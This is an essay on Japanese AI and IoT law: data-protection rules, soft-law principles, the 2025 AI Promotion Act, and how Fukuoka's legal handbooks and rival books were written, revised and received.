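The factory must specify why it collects the footage and use it only for that purpose. It normally needs each worker's consent to share the footage with another company, but contractors are an exception. The factory can send the footage to the developer to improve the factory's own guard, as long as it supervises the developer's work. The developer cannot use the footage to build a product for other customers, because that goes beyond the job it was given.

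The 2017 reform lets a business share data without people's consent if it first processes the data so that nobody can identify them or restore the original. The business must also follow rules on publication and handling. This suits tables of shift times better than video, where blurring the hands would make the data useless for training. Since April 2022, companies have also been able to use a lighter form of processing, which replaces names and other identifiers. They can then reuse the data internally for new purposes but generally cannot pass it on.

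Generative AI raised the same questions on a larger scale. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI not to acquire sensitive information without consent and to explain in Japanese what it used people's data for. Tanaka and colleagues add that complying with the Act may not satisfy the public. Railway operators were criticized for using face-recognition cameras in stations even though the cameras complied. Staff can also press for answers through their union. In August 2024 IBM Japan settled a dispute over AI-assisted pay decisions by disclosing to the union which factors the system considered.

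### Principles before statutes

Apart from such general laws, Japan relied on soft law, meaning non-binding government principles and guidelines. The Cabinet Office committee began work in May 2018, and the government adopted its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019, the same month the IoT book's second edition came out. The seven principles are human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency.

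Matsumoto and Watanabe explained the choice of soft law as a way to avoid alarming people and holding back a young technology. To make accountability achievable for companies, they said a developer need not explain every cause of an accident but should keep logs that a third party could use to investigate it. They also cited a warning from Kozuka, a member of another government panel, that whether a business had followed the principles could be very important in deciding if it was negligent or its product was defective.

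If so, a voluntary principle can cost a company money. The ministry took a more cautious version of this view in 2026. In its view, following the government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, first issued in April 2024, does not prove that a company took care, and departing from them does not prove negligence. But a company that analysed its risks in line with the guidelines has a better argument that it could not have foreseen an unusual accident.

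By February 2024, when he gave his lecture on AI governance, *AIのガバナンス*, Fukuoka was treating law as one means of control among several, alongside company rules, staff training, approval procedures and contracts. Where the law was unclear, he recommended a risk-based approach, with stronger precautions for larger risks, and he noted that legal risk is only one of the risks businesses face. He also discussed co-regulation, in which a statute sets the aim and companies design their own procedures. Under Japan's law on large digital platforms, for example, the operators report on their procedures to the government, which reviews them and publishes the results.

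In the lecture, as in his committee remarks, he asked businesses to settle things among themselves before trouble starts. But his subject had changed. The eight legal risks of generative AI he listed ranged from infringing copyright to spreading fake news, and did not include physical injury. He also quoted copyright scholars who feared that the public would treat the government's draft guidance on AI and copyright as the only approved reading of the law. People could treat any soft law this way, including the principles he had helped to write.

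In May 2025 Japan passed its first general statute on AI, the AI Promotion Act. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters in the Cabinet and required the government to draw up a basic plan. Businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the Act gives them no specific duties beyond that and sets no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise or guide the companies concerned.

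This is deliberately much lighter than the European Union's AI Act. An expert report to the government in February 2025 had recommended relying on existing law and soft law, and adding regulation only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work. The ministries updated the business guidelines in March 2026, a month before the liability guide. None of this gave the worker with the crushed fingers a new claim, so the worker would still have to sue under the Civil Code or the Product Liability Act.

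## How the books were revised and received

Fukuoka and colleagues published a second edition of *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* in March 2019, less than two years after the first. The rules on data and copyright had changed enough in that time to make a handbook out of date. New rules on personal information and copyright had taken effect, the Diet had passed the protection for shared data, and the economy ministry had issued its contract guidelines. The law on accidents barely changed while these books were in print.

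The same three lawyers wrote both editions, and the second has 324 pages, up from 299. Twenty-five extra pages is not much for four changes of that size, so the lawyers probably also cut or rewrote older passages.

The National Diet Library prints only the opening of the contents list for the second edition and none for the first, so it is hard to say which passages were revised. The publisher's summary of Fukuoka and colleagues' second edition drops the earlier summary's definition of IoT and talk of an "IoT society", and begins with the laws a reader needs for building systems and handling data. The publisher apparently thought that buyers in 2019 already knew what IoT was and had a system to build, although the book itself still opened with the basics.

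The AI book changed more visibly. In November 2020 *AIの法律と論点* became *AIの法律* ("The Law of AI"), dropping the word 論点 ("points at issue"). The new title was easier to justify by 2020 because the Diet had settled some of the points that were open in 2018, such as whether a company could supply other people's works to someone else for training. But the title may have been changed only to make it shorter. The new version has 488 pages and an index, and cost 4,400 yen. The catalogue names only Fukuoka as editor.

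Neither Kuwata nor Ryoya is among the eleven lawyers who wrote the 2020 book, so Fukuoka led two separate teams. Hirao and colleagues include a labour and insolvency lawyer, a former news reporter who handles corporate scandals, a specialist in food technology, and a lawyer with an engineering background who handles disputes over defective high-technology products. The firm's profiles describe their current work, and some of these specialisms may be newer than the book. If the lawyers already had them when they wrote it, the book could have covered dismissals, factory accidents or farm robots.

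### The alternatives on the shelf

Yanaga and Shishido's *Robot / AI to Ho* (*ロボット・AIと法*, "The Laws of Robots and Artificial Intelligence") was the main academic alternative. The 328-page book came out in April 2018. Eleven of its thirteen contributors taught at universities. The other two were a researcher at a private company and Kensaku Fukui, a practising intellectual property lawyer. Shishido later wrote that the book would have been less practical without Fukui and the competition law researcher Yoshiharu Ichikawa.

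Shishido, Kudo and colleagues (2018) mostly take one field of law each and ask whether its basic ideas still work, on topics including criminal responsibility, robot surgery and autonomous weapons. In a chapter on contracts, Makiko Kimura moves from vending machines to computer networks and then AI, asking whether an exchange between a person and a machine can create a contract and whether a computer can be somebody's agent. If the bearing detector ordered a spare part by itself, for example, Kimura would ask whether the factory had agreed to buy it. Fukuoka's team at the ministry, by contrast, assumed that a contract existed and advised on what to write in it, such as whether the developer may reuse the parameters.

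The two approaches are most similar in Fukui's chapter, which discusses training data, algorithms, trained models and AI output in turn. Fukuoka's December 2017 newsletter covers nearly the same topics.

Shishido described the book as an introduction to law for people who work on robots and AI and a "reintroduction" for lawyers, admitting that this was partly a sales pitch. In the book, he took no position on whether "robot and AI law" was a field of its own. That debate probably matters more to law students than to company lawyers working on contracts.

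The closer competitors were books by other practitioners. In July 2019, Hattori, Nakamura and colleagues published *第4次産業革命と法律実務* ("The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Legal Practice"), a 247-page guide that covered cloud computing as well as IoT, big data and AI. Its subtitle includes 保護対策 ("protective measures"), and one of its four authors is a patent attorney, so it probably gave more attention to how a company secures rights in its technology. *Legal Frontier in AI, IoT and Big Data* (2019), a 232-page book by another law firm, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, followed two months later. Counting Fukuoka's second edition, three practitioner books on AI and IoT appeared in just over six months. Publishers clearly expected them to sell, though law firms also write such books to show clients what they know.

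Scholars meanwhile continued to debate the foundations. In *AI to Shakai to Ho* ("AI, Society and Law"), Shishido, Ooya and colleagues (2020) collected roundtable discussions that a law quarterly had printed over two years from spring 2018. The subtitle is a question about whether a paradigm shift is taking place. The book appeared in August 2020, three months before *AIの法律*.

### Few traces of readers

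The reception of Fukuoka's two handbooks is poorly documented. No independent signed review of either is known, whether in a law journal or on an in-house lawyer's blog, and no syllabus or government report is known to rely on them. The only known praise is the publisher's description of the 2020 version as essential reading. Company lawyers may still have used the handbooks, since they rarely write about the manuals they consult.

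Nobody is known to have examined Fukuoka's handbooks as critically as some academic books on the same subject. Yokota wrote a 19-page essay on *AIと憲法* ("AI and the Constitution"), reporting the objections of a research group that had discussed it. Some members asked whether automatic decisions might be fairer than an official's when the law fixes the criteria, because a program has no whims. Yokota replied that such a system can overlook circumstances that nobody can put into numbers. Other members objected that the book's concern about losing the public sphere rested on an ideal that had never described Japan. A reviewer of Fukuoka's handbooks might have asked, for example, whether advice from a corporate law firm suits a small developer that has to accept whatever contract its customer offers.

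His IoT book is also missing from the reading list at the end of Shishido's opening chapter, although it had been out for a year. The list has two government reports and three books from 2017, including one on robot law by Hirano, the scholar of product liability. Because the list has only five entries and is meant for newcomers, the omission is weak evidence that scholars disregarded the book. Fukuoka and the scholars may have belonged to different professional circles. Four of the thirteen contributors to *Robot / AI to Ho* also wrote for *AIと憲法*, and Yokota, who reviewed *AIと憲法*, had written a chapter of *Robot / AI to Ho*.

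No sales figures are public, and the indirect evidence is inconclusive. The revisions of 2019 and 2020 suggest that the earlier versions had sold reasonably well, since a publisher does not pay for a new edition unless it expects to sell it. But a handbook with outdated copyright rules is almost unsellable, so Shojihomu might have wanted a replacement even after modest sales.

According to library catalogues, at least five prefectural libraries hold the 2017 IoT book and at least seven hold *AIの法律*. Toyama, Ishikawa and Aichi have both. CiNii, the university library catalogue, lists *Robot / AI to Ho* at 300 libraries. That count is not comparable with the public library figures, because university libraries are more likely to hold a textbook by professors. None of these figures measures how often the books were borrowed.

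Fukuoka's career is much better documented. In his 2024 lecture, he listed five further appointments between 2020 and 2023, including to an expert panel on an AI charter for the telecommunications group NTT, an economy ministry group on putting AI principles into practice, and a Digital Agency task force. The books may have helped him get these appointments, but he had already joined two government committees by 2018, and officials could judge him by his work there.

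His influence is easier to trace through the contract guidelines he helped draft. The government revised them in December 2019, and the economy ministry still listed them among its main guidance on AI contracts in April 2026. Companies that never read either handbook may therefore have used clauses that he and the rest of the drafting team wrote for the guidelines, which were free.

### What the later books kept

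Books on contracts soon followed. Shojihomu published Fukuoka and Matsumura's *Data Contract Law (Second Edition)* in 2021, and Fukuoka covered the developer's side in *The law relating to AI development and points for contract drafting*. This focus on contracts fits his early advice to rely on them.

In his other books, Fukuoka moved away from machines. The 2024 lecture lists a textbook on AI and data ethics (2022), books on AI profiling and on generative AI (both 2023), and a 2024 book on decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on rules written in software. None has IoT in its title. The firm's older profile lists IoT among his fields, while the lecture lists AI, Web3 and the metaverse.

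Profiling means using patterns in old data to predict something about a particular person, such as their health or creditworthiness. Constitutional scholars had argued about it before Fukuoka co-wrote *Legal Issues in AI Profiling*. Suppose a program studies the footage from the press and predicts that one operator has a bad back. The factory needs consent to acquire medical information. As Yokota recounts, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto argued in *AIと憲法* that the prediction counts as acquiring it if people would ordinarily take the prediction for a fact. He relied on a 1964 privacy judgment that protected information readers might believe to be true of someone's private life. Supervisors have always guessed at workers' health without asking for consent, so Yamamoto had to explain why a computer's guess is different. He answered that the prediction is accurate and appears as output that others can read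 and believe. This is a reasonable test, though it leaves a factory to judge how convincing its own software is.

Fukuoka wrote *Legal Risks and Countermeasures for Generative AI* with Matsushita, a colleague from the contract drafting team who has an engineering background. The book came from Nikkei BP, a business publisher, rather than Shojihomu, and an expanded edition appeared in December 2025. The 335-page new edition cost 2,700 yen, well below the price of *AIの法律* five years earlier, so the publisher was probably aiming at managers as well as lawyers.

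Judging by its chapter titles, Fukuoka's 2025 book keeps much of the early scheme. After an overview, one chapter covers risks in developing and training AI, and the next covers risks in generating and using output. The last two, labelled as applied, cover building generative AI systems and the position of companies that provide AI. His 2017 newsletter made much the same split between making a model and using it. Copyright and personal data are still prominent, and both matter to far more companies now that ordinary office staff use these systems.

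Trade secrets also stayed on the list. In 2017 Fukuoka recommended secrecy to developers who wanted to protect a trained model, whereas the publisher's summary of the 2025 book names leaks of trade secrets as a danger of using AI. An engineer at the factory who pastes a year of readings and the maintenance log into an outside chatbot could give away the information that the earlier advice was meant to protect. The summary adds infringement of rights in a person's likeness, and automation by AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

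Neither the chapter titles nor the summary mentions physical accidents. The economy ministry took up that question and commissioned みずほリサーチ＆テクノロジーズ's *令和7年度技術開発調査等推進事業（AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する調査研究及び研究会運営）調査報告書* (2026), a study of civil liability for the use of AI. The company finished it in March 2026, a month before the ministry's own guide. The guide has separate sections on how to prove a claim and on procedure in international disputes. A factory would need the latter if the developer of its press guard were abroad. In the introduction, the ministry writes that liability needs attention now because companies are developing and deploying IoT products and robots with built-in AI, and pooling data to run them.
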